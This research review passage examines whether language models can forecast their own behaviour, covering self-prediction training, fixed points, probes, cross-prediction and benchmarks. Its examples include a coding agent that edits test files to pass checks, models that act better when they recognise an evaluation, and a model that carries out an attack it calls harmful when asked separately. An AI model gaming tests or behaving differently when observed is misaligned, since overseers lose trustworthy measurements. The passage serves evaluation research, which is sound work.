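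where $L_c$ is the classification error and $L_s$ the squared error of the self-prediction. The prediction and the hidden values both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce $L_s$ by improving the prediction or by making the hidden values easier to predict.

The networks became simpler by two measures. The weights in their final layer clustered more tightly around zero, and an estimate of the number of parameters the network effectively uses fell in all three tasks, with larger drops at higher $w_s$. Classification accuracy hardly changed in most cases, but the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when $w_s$ was 20 or more. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they did not test this. They compared the self-predicting networks only with networks that had no second task, so a different second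 task might have had part of the same effect.

Later work has built on this idea. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines whether an agent that learns to predict its own attention also becomes better at predicting other agents. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the network predicts how altering part of its structure would affect its function, rather than its present internal state.

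Researchers can train a language model's self-predictions to match its behaviour, or its behaviour to match its self-predictions. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rule for how it handles a type of request, and separately had it respond to requests of that type. They then rewarded agreement between the two. When they updated only the rules, another model's success at using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they updated only the behaviour, the model began to follow its stated rules, and its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. A developer may well want the second result, since it makes the model safer. But a self-prediction score would improve in both cases, and only in the first has the model learned to describe behaviour it already had.

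### Training a model on its own record

Training changes behaviour even when nobody intends it to. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour to see whether self-knowledge can be taught. They studied the tendency to say yes, using a large set of yes-or-no questions that language models had written for Anthropic. Answering "yes" affirms a behaviour in some of these questions and denies it in others. The target, which they call the acquiescence gap, is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They chose it because it differs from model to model, so knowing how AI systems generally answer is little help in predicting it.

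In the main version, each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was that model's own measured rate. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories of question left out of training and measured the behaviour again. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gaps, and how much the gap changed during training.

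| Model | Before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.269 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

All four models predicted themselves better after training, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a fixed-point problem. The model learns from a record of its earlier behaviour, and the record stays accurate only if learning it doesn't change that behaviour. Gemma came close to a fixed point in one round. They conclude that how close a model gets depends on how much its behaviour shifts, and that Llama, which shifted most, partly describes its earlier behaviour.

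Their numbers support this only in part. DeepSeek's behaviour changed least, yet its forecasts matched its old behaviour worst. Llama's forecasts fitted its new behaviour better than its old, and the figure of 0.93 is probably an underestimate because it rests on a smaller sample of questions. Only Qwen's forecasts clearly fitted the old behaviour better. A tester who scored the trained Qwen against the record of its original behaviour would have reported 0.95 instead of 0.85. The same mistake would have lowered Llama's score.

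The training also moved some models' behaviour closer to the average of other models. On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, the four models' descriptions of themselves became more accurate by 0.04 to 0.41 in correlation. For three of the four, a forecast based only on the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, by 0.05 to 0.13, so part of their apparent gain in self-knowledge came from becoming more typical. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this outside forecast's gain from each model's own, which leaves 0.29 for Gemma and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the others. DeepSeek's 0.14 is weak evidence of learning, because its own forecasts improved by only 0.04 and the rest comes from the outside forecast getting worse.

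Two other versions of the training tested how far the learning generalises. In the first, the models learned how much their rate differed from that of a typical model. This raised Gemma's remainder on DiscrimEval to 0.40 but left DeepSeek's slightly below zero. The second followed Binder and colleagues and used 30,000 examples of the model predicting a property of its next answer, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its general descriptions of its own behaviour went only from 0.18 to 0.19. On DiscrimEval, Llama's gain from this training came entirely from its behaviour becoming more typical.

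Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the processing behind an answer already contains its second word, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations isn't present in the processing of any single prompt, so under their hypothesis the model can only memorise the rate for each family of questions. This would explain why neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question.

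Binder and colleagues saw the same shift when they finetuned their models. They mention it mainly in footnotes, but their scoring allows for it. They scored each finetuned model's predictions against its behaviour after finetuning. They also used that behaviour to train a second model to predict the first, which should have given the second model a slight advantage. To check that finetuning hadn't merely made the models more predictable, they resampled the prompts so that the answers were about equally varied before and after finetuning. The models still predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. This check controls only for how varied the answers are. A finetuned model could give equally varied answers while following a simpler rule, although a capable second model should then have learned that rule too.

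In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finetuning data included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly followed the change. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

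### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to ask for the forecast in a separate context, so that neither the question nor the answer appears in the acting run. Binder and colleagues do this, and Pres and colleagues likewise sample rules and behaviour separately. With an agent, the tester must also make sure that no memory file or shared folder carries the forecast into the acting run. To get a forecast halfway through a run, the tester copies the history up to that point, puts the question to the copy, and lets the original continue. Copying uses extra tokens, and keeping the forecast separate makes the test less realistic, because in practice an engineer may ask an agent for its odds and then tell it to go ahead in the same conversation. A separate context also can't undo changes that training has already made to the weights.

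The tester can compare runs with and without the forecast to find out whether it matters in that conversation. Asking alone may change behaviour, since a question about editing test files draws attention to the possibility. Survey researchers call this the mere-measurement effect, and Blandfort and Pawar state that their test assumes no such effect. A careful design assigns runs at random to three groups: one with no question, one in which the agent answers the question, and one in which it reads a forecast chosen by the tester. The tester can trace $R(p)$ by varying that forecast. This design needs many runs. If the agent edits the files about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change at the usual 5% significance level takes nearly 400 runs in each group, and a 5-point change takes about four times as many.

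After each round of training on self-prediction, the tester has to rerun the whole behavioural evaluation and score the forecasts against the new measurements. The tester also needs an outside forecast from before and after training, such as the average of other models, to see how much of the improvement comes from the behaviour becoming easier for anyone to predict.

When the agent will always see its forecast, the tester can make the fixed point the target. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend procedures that choose the best forecast for the behaviour as last measured, then measure again, because this removes the incentive to steer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of repeated retraining converges if the error measure is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the predictor has only a small effect on the data, and that it can fail to converge if any of their conditions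 is missing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes versions that prevent large jumps between rounds, much like the engineer's half-steps. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a broad class of methods that learn from one example at a time also converges to a stable predictor if their average excess error, compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

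Each correction requires a new measurement, and noise limits how close the tester can get to the fixed point. With 50 runs per forecast, the measured rate for the milder agent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. By the fourth correction the forecast should be only 3 points from the fixed point, so further corrections based on 50 runs each would mostly reflect noise. There may also be no fixed point, or there may be several, as with the bank run. A fixed point can also be a poor forecast by other standards. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable predictor can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

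## What the predictor is told and how much it may compute

Even if an agent never sees a forecast, the predictor may be unable to reach the target because it lacks the information it needs or the time to use it. Suppose half of the projects the engineer hands over have a broken test suite, and nobody knows which ones until the work begins. The agent finishes 90% of jobs when the suite works and 10% when it doesn't. If she asks for a forecast from the task description alone, the best answer is always 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the agent can look through the files first, it can forecast 90% or 10% depending on whether the suite works, which lowers the expected score to 0.09. Even an agent that knew its own abilities perfectly would have an expected score of 0.25 from the description alone, because it wouldn't know whether the suite works.

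In general, a predictor with information $I$ does best by forecasting $P_I$, the probability of the event given $I$. Its expected Brier score is then

$$E[P_I(1-P_I)],$$

and extra information can lower this figure but never raise it. The best possible score therefore depends on what the tester lets the predictor see.

A predictor can also have all the relevant information but too little computation to use it. At temperature 0, with arithmetic that doesn't vary between runs, a model's answer follows entirely from its weights and the prompt, and the model has both when a tester asks it to predict that answer. But a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it normally reasons for 500 tokens before answering, it can do only a small fraction of that computation when it has to predict the answer in a single token.

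### Letting the model reason before it predicts

If the tester allows written reasoning, the model can work out its answer to the task there and then report the property the tester asked about. This is self-simulation. Similarly, a person asked whether her answer to 17 × 24 will be even can multiply, get 408 and say yes. Her forecast is correct, but she made it after doing the task.

With reasoning switched off, the forecast has to come from what the model computes while it reads the question and writes a short reply. An accurate forecast then shows that the model can predict something about a long answer with little computation. *Me, Myself, and π* treats a ban on written reasoning as enough to prevent self-simulation. That is plausible for a verdict that normally follows a page of argument, but doubtful for the first word of an answer, which the model computes in one step when it answers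 and may be able to compute the same way when it predicts. An instruction not to think step by step may not stop a model that reasons by default, so it is safer to turn reasoning off in the settings and check how many tokens the model used.

If the model can reason without limit before predicting, the test mostly measures how well it can reproduce its own answer. This can reveal inconsistency, but the prediction may take as much compute as the behaviour and arrive no sooner. Agents gain less from unlimited reasoning, because they can't learn the contents of an unopened file by reasoning.

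Capping the predictor's budget lets the tester see how accuracy depends on computation. If an answer usually takes 2,000 tokens, she could allow 0, 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens for the forecast and plot the scores. A model that predicts well with 50 tokens has found a shortcut. If accuracy improves only as the budget approaches 2,000, the model is probably doing the task. The budget should cover all the computation the predictor uses, including the tokens an agent uses to look around before it estimates the resources it will need.

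### Predicting a word or a verdict without reasoning

Introspect-Bench, the benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π*, forbids written reasoning in its two self-prediction tasks. The first uses 200 open-ended questions, mostly requests for creative writing. The model must name the word at a given position in the answer it would give at temperature 0, and it scores a point only for an exact match.

The second task uses ethical dilemmas with two options. The researchers generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. The model reasons about each dilemma ten times, and each time then states a probability for each option. The average of those probabilities, $p$, is the target. The model then predicts, without reasoning, the probabilities that its "future self" will state. For a baseline, it also gives its immediate view of the dilemma, without reasoning and from a prompt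 that doesn't mention prediction.

| Model | Word at a given position | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% |
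| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% |

The word scores are hard to interpret. The main text gives the positions as 1 to 10, but the appendix gives 1 to 3, and the published figures pool all positions. Early words may be easy to guess, since many answers open with "The", which is also the sample reply in the prompt. We can't tell how much of the 60% reflects skill without the score of a predictor that always names the most common word at each position.

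The percentages for the second task have a more basic problem, which is that the paper does not define them. It does define another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the forecast $q$ equals $p$ and grows as they differ. Suppose a model's immediate view is 90/10 in favour of the first option, its view after reasoning is 60/40, and its prediction is 70/30. The prediction has a divergence of 0.02 from the reasoned view, compared with 0.31 for the immediate one. This is a good baseline, because a model whose reasoning seldom changes its mind could otherwise score well by reporting its first reaction.

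For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned view than the immediate answer was, although the paper shows this only in a graph. The researchers conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But asking a model to predict its considered view might just make it hedge. In the example above, a forecast of 50/50 would also have a divergence of 0.02, and a model needs no self-knowledge to predict 50/50 for every dilemma. A constant 50/50 forecast would therefore be a useful second baseline.

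In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also found that the prediction prompt spread attention over more of the text in one late layer. When they put that attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer, it accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's leaning between the two options. The prompt therefore changes how the model processes the dilemma, but that would be true whether it prompted self-prediction or caution.

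Models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$), across these tasks and two others. In one, the model identifies the prompt that produced a given text, and in the other, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. However, the table of scores has an extra row labelled "Self Introspection", with 54.6% for words and 68.7% for verdicts. The ten named models average about 52% and 62%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether their rows contain only predictions about themselves.

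### Predicting associations, refusals and difficulty

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 models on three other kinds of target and did not forbid reasoning. In the first test, a model lists five words it associates with a given word. In a separate session, it sees a set of words from the party game Taboo and has to say which of them were on its list. The best model, o4-mini, classified 63% of the words correctly. Most of the words shown had not been on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have beaten the 50% that the paper gives as the score for guessing, and possibly o4-mini's 63%. The models instead said "yes" to far too many words.

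The second test uses about 1,000 questions, some on topics such as crime that models are supposed to avoid. The model predicts whether it will answer a question, receives the question in a second session, and judges in a third whether its response was an answer. OpenAI's o4-mini did best again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%, though the benchmark counts a badly formatted reply as an error. For nearly all the models, most errors were cases where the model predicted that it would not answer and then judged that it had. Because the model judges its own response, some of these errors could be mistakes in the judgment rather than in the prediction.

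In the third test, a model sees four exam questions with their correct answers and ranks them from easiest to hardest for itself. The true ranking puts questions it answered correctly ahead of those it got wrong, and orders each group by the number of tokens used. The score is the percentage of the six pairs of questions that the model puts in the right order. Large models scored around 70%, with GPT-4.1 highest at 73%, and small ones around 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, no better than the 68.7% of four counterparts without reasoning, although they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). More computation therefore did not produce better forecasts, even though a model could in principle have worked through all four questions before ranking them. Because the models ran at their default settings, token counts would vary between runs and some pairs would change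 order, so even a perfect predictor would score below 100%.

Across the three tests, o4-mini averaged 73%, and only two other models exceeded two-thirds. Ezra and colleagues conclude that current models lack a meaningful awareness of how they would respond. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026. Even for the tested models, the comparison with chance is unreliable because the baseline in the first test is doubtful.

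In another experiment, they asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could have used information it had when writing the question but would lack when answering it. For example, it could multiply two large primes, give only the product in the question, and ask for a digit of each prime. The model that wrote the question would know the answer, but a fresh copy would have to factor the product.

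### Reading a forecast from the model's internal state

A model that forecasts its own behaviour poorly in words may still contain the information needed to predict it. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, looked for this information in the model's internal activity. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts, saved the activity in the 18th of its 32 layers at the last token of each prompt, and recorded what the model did next. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the behaviour from the saved activity. On a new prompt, the probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything.

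One multiple-choice question asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or break it down. The model's answer begins "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits both options, and only later mentions breaking down bone. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes predicted the final choice better than chance, though their accuracy varied a lot between sets.

To reduce mistakes, Ashok and May let the probe abstain. They used a separate set of examples to find a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. The system returns the probe's prediction as the answer when its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise lets the model reason as usual. Across 27 classification datasets, this reduced the cost of running the model by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. The method, known as conformal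 prediction, mathematically guarantees a limit on the error rate, but only if new prompts resemble those used to set the threshold.

The probes predicted some behaviours better than others. For 83% of prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse. They did so for 15% of prompts in a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. These predictions were right over 90% of the time on both sets. The probes could rarely predict how confident the model's answer would be, and did little better than chance at predicting whether it would be wrong. Accuracy was slightly lower for longer outputs and higher for larger models. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, the version presented at NeurIPS, adds that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training)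 by 91%.

A successful probe shows that information about the later behaviour is present when the forecast is due, but the model may still be unable to put it into words. The probe has been trained on labelled examples of the model's behaviour, often around a thousand, while a model asked to predict in words may have had no such training. Such training did help Llama-3.3-70B predict its next answers, as the previous section described. A probe may also be detecting features of the prompt rather than any plan for the answer. For example, requests for help with a crime tend to produce refusals, and a classifier given only the text could also learn that pattern.

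Probes can therefore help a tester interpret a failure. If a probe predicts the behaviour well but the model's stated forecast doesn't, the target was achievable and the problem lies in reporting. If the probe fails too, the target may still have been achievable, because a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

The timing of the probe's output also matters, because counting only detections can make a probe look better at forecasting than it is. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines probes meant to warn that a model is about to get stuck in a repetitive loop. On a Mistral model, they detected 99% of the failures, but fewer than half of the alarms were early warnings, and the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. Probes on Apertus and Llama models gave early warning more than half the time.

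### What uncomputability results rule out

Some writers argue that there are mathematical limits on self-prediction that no amount of information or computation can overcome. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, starts from chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. If a predictor starts with an error of $\epsilon$, its error after $t$ steps is at least $C\epsilon e^{\lambda t}$, where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states move apart. Once the error reaches the largest tolerable value, $\delta$, the forecast is no longer useful. This happens no later than

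$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ per step, $C = 1$, an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, $T$ is about 23 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about 14 steps.

Ganguly goes beyond this standard theory by claiming that an agent whose reasoning is consistent and computable cannot work out its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. He argues that the agent would have to verify its predictor for every starting state and every length of time, and he links this task to Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop.

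The proof sketch doesn't establish this. A proof would normally need a method for turning any program into a chaotic environment whose prediction horizon reveals whether the program halts, and Ganguly asserts the link without giving such a method. The formula for $T$ also undermines his argument, because if the agent knows the constants in it, the horizon can't be longer than $T$ and there are only finitely many steps to check. He also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Proving that a predictor stays accurate is a different task, and the sketch doesn't derive one from the other.

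Turing's work does imply that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever edit the test files. But this result is about all agents, with no limit on how long they run. If the engineer's agent has to stop after 70 tool calls, she can find out what it does by running it.

In a finite test, the obstacle is how much computation a prediction takes. Ganguly mentions computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that for some processes the only way to learn the outcome is to go through all the steps. If an agent's run is like this, no forecast made with little computation will get its details right, although a coarser target, such as the rate at which it edits test files, may still be predictable. Self-simulation is possible in principle because, as Ezra and colleagues note, a universal Turing machine can simulate any Turing machine, including itself. They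 suggest giving language models a tool for running themselves and warn that a model might then call itself forever. With such a tool, a self-prediction test would measure little more than whether two runs agree.

### Asking about one situation and measuring another

Testers should collect the forecast and the behaviour with the same prompt, tools, reasoning setting and model version. Too little detail about the situation can also lower the score, and models tend to predict their own rates better when they see the exact test items.

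Even a detailed question about a situation differs from being in it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a simulated replay of a security incident. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often carried out an attack in the replay that it called harmful to real people when the researchers asked about it separately. Most of the other models they tested also did this to some extent. The researchers had asked for a judgement about harm rather than a forecast, so the models didn't strictly mispredict themselves. But a tester who took those judgements as predictions that the models wouldn't carry out the attack would have been badly wrong.

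Research on preferences allows a more detailed comparison, because it measures what models say they prefer and then what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models choose between every pair of 72 entities, and used the choices to rank them. In separate queries, they measured four kinds of behaviour that the ranking might predict:

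| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusals to give such advice | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, with more refusals for less-preferred entities |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with prize money for an entity | Better for preferred entities in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
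| Success on agentic tasks | No detectable effect |

The relation is strongest where the behaviour most resembles the original question. Asking which entity a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one deserves a donation, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that calling the decision subjective in their prompt may have invited models to use their own preferences. Success on an agentic task depends on many things besides preference. The last two rows show that a stated preference is a poor substitute for a forecast of performance. They don't show failures of self-prediction, because the models had not forecast that they would work harder for the entities they liked. The researchers kept reasoning to a minimum, and models that deliberate may behave differently. Other measures of effort can also give a different result. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with an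 agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

A model's choices can be consistent within one format but not across formats. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy, averaged over seven models and four subjects. But the paper also reports a gap between those rankings and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference questions than in strategic games. One way to narrow such gaps is to attach consequences to the choice. For example, the models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had to carry out the tasks they chose.

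The answer options can matter as much as the situation. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons between values and once from the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons only, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weak preferences no longer affected the abstract ranking. When models could give neutral answers in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

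In this last case, the correlation was lowest even though the options matched. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that few decisions were left for ranking the values. A tester who allows "it depends" should therefore treat it as one of the outcomes to predict, rather than discard it. The number of values is also a limitation, because two unrelated rankings of 16 items typically have a correlation about 0.26 away from zero by chance. Showing the models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas didn't reliably make their decisions match those rankings, and for the Claude models it made the match worse.

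Forecasting in the same context as the behaviour can conflict with keeping the two separate. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, earlier studies that found a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour used separate sessions with poorly matched contexts, so their results couldn't show whether the models were really inconsistent. Some of those studies also asked about broad personality traits, which only weakly predict specific actions, even in people. The tester can avoid the conflict by asking a copy of the model with the same history for the forecast, as in the previous section.

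### When a model recognises the test

Two copies with the same history can still differ in whether they treat the situation as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test while it was working, but often identified this purpose when asked afterwards. A request for a forecast might likewise lead the predicting copy to suspect a test. It would then describe how it behaves under observation, while the acting copy would behave as it does when it suspects nothing.

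If the acting copy recognises the test too, the forecast may be accurate for the test but wrong for ordinary use. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the replayed scenarios but also suspected a test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

Suppose the engineer's agent edits test files in 30% of ordinary jobs but in only 5% of jobs it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of her test jobs and treats the rest as ordinary, she will measure a rate of 17.5%. A forecast of 30% would then be 12.5 points off in her test, even though it is right about ordinary work. A forecast of 17.5% would get a perfect score but greatly understate the risk in ordinary work. She can check the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion and score those runs separately, although an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better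 check is to score the same forecasts against logs of ordinary jobs, if the forecast question describes those jobs.

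## Showing that a forecast is about the system itself

Suppose the engineer's agent forecasts that it will edit the test files in 5% of ordinary jobs, and the forecast matches her logs. The agent may still have no knowledge of itself. If most coding agents edit the tests in about 5% of jobs, it could have learned the figure from articles about them in its training data, and any other model trained on those articles could have made the same forecast.

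AI assistants behave alike in many ways. Blandfort and Pawar forecast each model's rates by averaging the measured rates of other models, without asking the model anything. These forecasts had an average correlation of 0.53 with the actual rates, while the models' forecasts of their own rates reached 0.24 at best.

A model's forecast about itself must be more accurate than forecasts by outsiders with the same evidence to count as evidence of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers use "privileged access" to mean a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how other people know them. Researchers have compared models' forecasts with those of several kinds of outsider, and each comparison tests a different explanation for an accurate forecast.

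### Training a second model to predict the first

In cross-prediction, one model forecasts another's behaviour. Binder and colleagues used it in their main experiment in 2024. They finetuned Llama 3 70B on 30,000 examples of questions about its own hypothetical answers, then finetuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples, all about Llama. They trained on six datasets, tested on six others, and didn't let the models reason in writing before forecasting. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, although more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

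The advantage also held in the other direction. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

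The forecasts also contained information that the training examples lacked. Those examples recorded only the answer at temperature 0, not how likely the alternatives were. Yet after Llama was trained on its own behavior, the mean absolute deviation between its forecast and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 on a task of continuing a list of animals. Cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3.

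The ability was limited, however. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of 0.8 points. Before finetuning, the models did about as well as a predictor that always gave the most common answer. Even after finetuning, they predicted poorly when the target depended on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't detect biases in their own answers, and finetuning didn't consistently help them on broader tests of self-knowledge or on coordinating with copies of themselves.

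Cross-prediction tests whether the forecasts come entirely from the training examples, but it doesn't rule out an advantage due to similarity. Lindsey discusses later work which argues that models predict each other better the more alike they are in behaviour or architecture. Since a model is most like itself, it would predict itself best even without any special access to its own workings. Lindsey thinks a model does have privileged access to its learned abstractions, but that these experiments don't show explicit awareness of its own processing. A tester could check for the effect of similarity by using a closely related model, such as another finetuned version of the same model, as the second predictor.

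Cross-prediction experiments with other targets have mostly found no advantage for self-prediction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were no better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether other models' answers were. This held even between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, which finetuning should affect similarly because they have the same number of layers and the same hidden size.

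Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Training improved the models' predictions, but Karvonen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of privileged access. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained three families of open models on questions that included the effects of prompt edits. Self-prediction improved overall, but comparisons between models gave no consistent evidence of privileged access.

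### Nine evaluations and fifteen ways to forecast

Blandfort and Pawar focus mainly on controls that need no finetuning. Their nine evaluations cover knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, cheating for points, lying, and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They tested twelve model configurations from six labs. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Each score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across an evaluation's conditions, and the table averages these scores over models and evaluations.

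| Information used | Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's own rate | 0.04 |
| Description | The rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Description | How often one of the model's values would outweigh another | 0.09 |
| Description | Which of two situations would make the model more likely to act | 0.22 |
| Description | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 |
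| The model's record in other conditions | The model's own rate | 0.19 |
| Record | The rate, according to an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| Record, as one block of text | The rate, according to the analyst | 0.30 |
| Exact test items | The model's own rate | 0.24 |
| Exact items | The rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
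| Exact items | Which of two situations would make the model more likely to act | 0.22 |
| New scenarios based on the description | How often the model acts in them | 0.14 |
| New scenarios based on the exact items | How often the model acts in them | 0.11 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average rate | 0.53 |

The researchers tuned their prompts on a separate development set to avoid choosing ones that happened to suit the test set. They wrote down thirteen expectations before scoring the test set, which they did only once. Nine expectations held, one held in part and three failed.

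### Changing whom the question is about

The rise in self-prediction from 0.04 to 0.24 with the exact items may not reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers showed the models the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, the correlation was 0.28. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of self-prediction.

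This control tests whether a forecast depends on the question being about the model. A model might answer a question about agents in general by imagining what it would do itself, especially if the prompt describes the situation as happening to "you", so Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the prompts in the third person. On the development data, the forecasts from exact items had correlations between 0.32 and 0.38 in every version, whoever the question was about. A model could still use its own reaction to an item to predict how other agents would react, so this control alone can't show whether a forecast is about the model itself.

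If self-predictions describe the individual model, they should also be worse at predicting other models' behaviour. However, the average of the other models' self-predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour, compared with 0.24 for the target's own self-predictions. Averaging gives the other models an advantage because their individual errors partly cancel. In a fairer comparison that did not average the predictions, each model's self-predictions had a mean correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

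Some forecasts may draw on inside information without describing the model itself. In the development data for exam accuracy, the researchers asked models to predict other models by name. The forecasts fitted the forecaster's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that reading an exam question triggers the model's own processing, which then influences the forecast whichever model it is asked to predict. On this account, the model uses information that an outsider lacks but doesn't treat it as being about itself. The evidence is weak because the self-advantage on this evaluation shrank to 0.03 in the test data.

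To test whether a model can use its past behaviour to predict itself better than an outsider could, researchers can give an outside analyst the same record. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the target model's name and its measured rates in other conditions. Claude's forecasts had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for models using their own records. Claude might simply have been better at reading data, so the researchers also had six smaller models read each other's records. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. The useful information was therefore in the record, and a retrieval system could supply it without any introspection.

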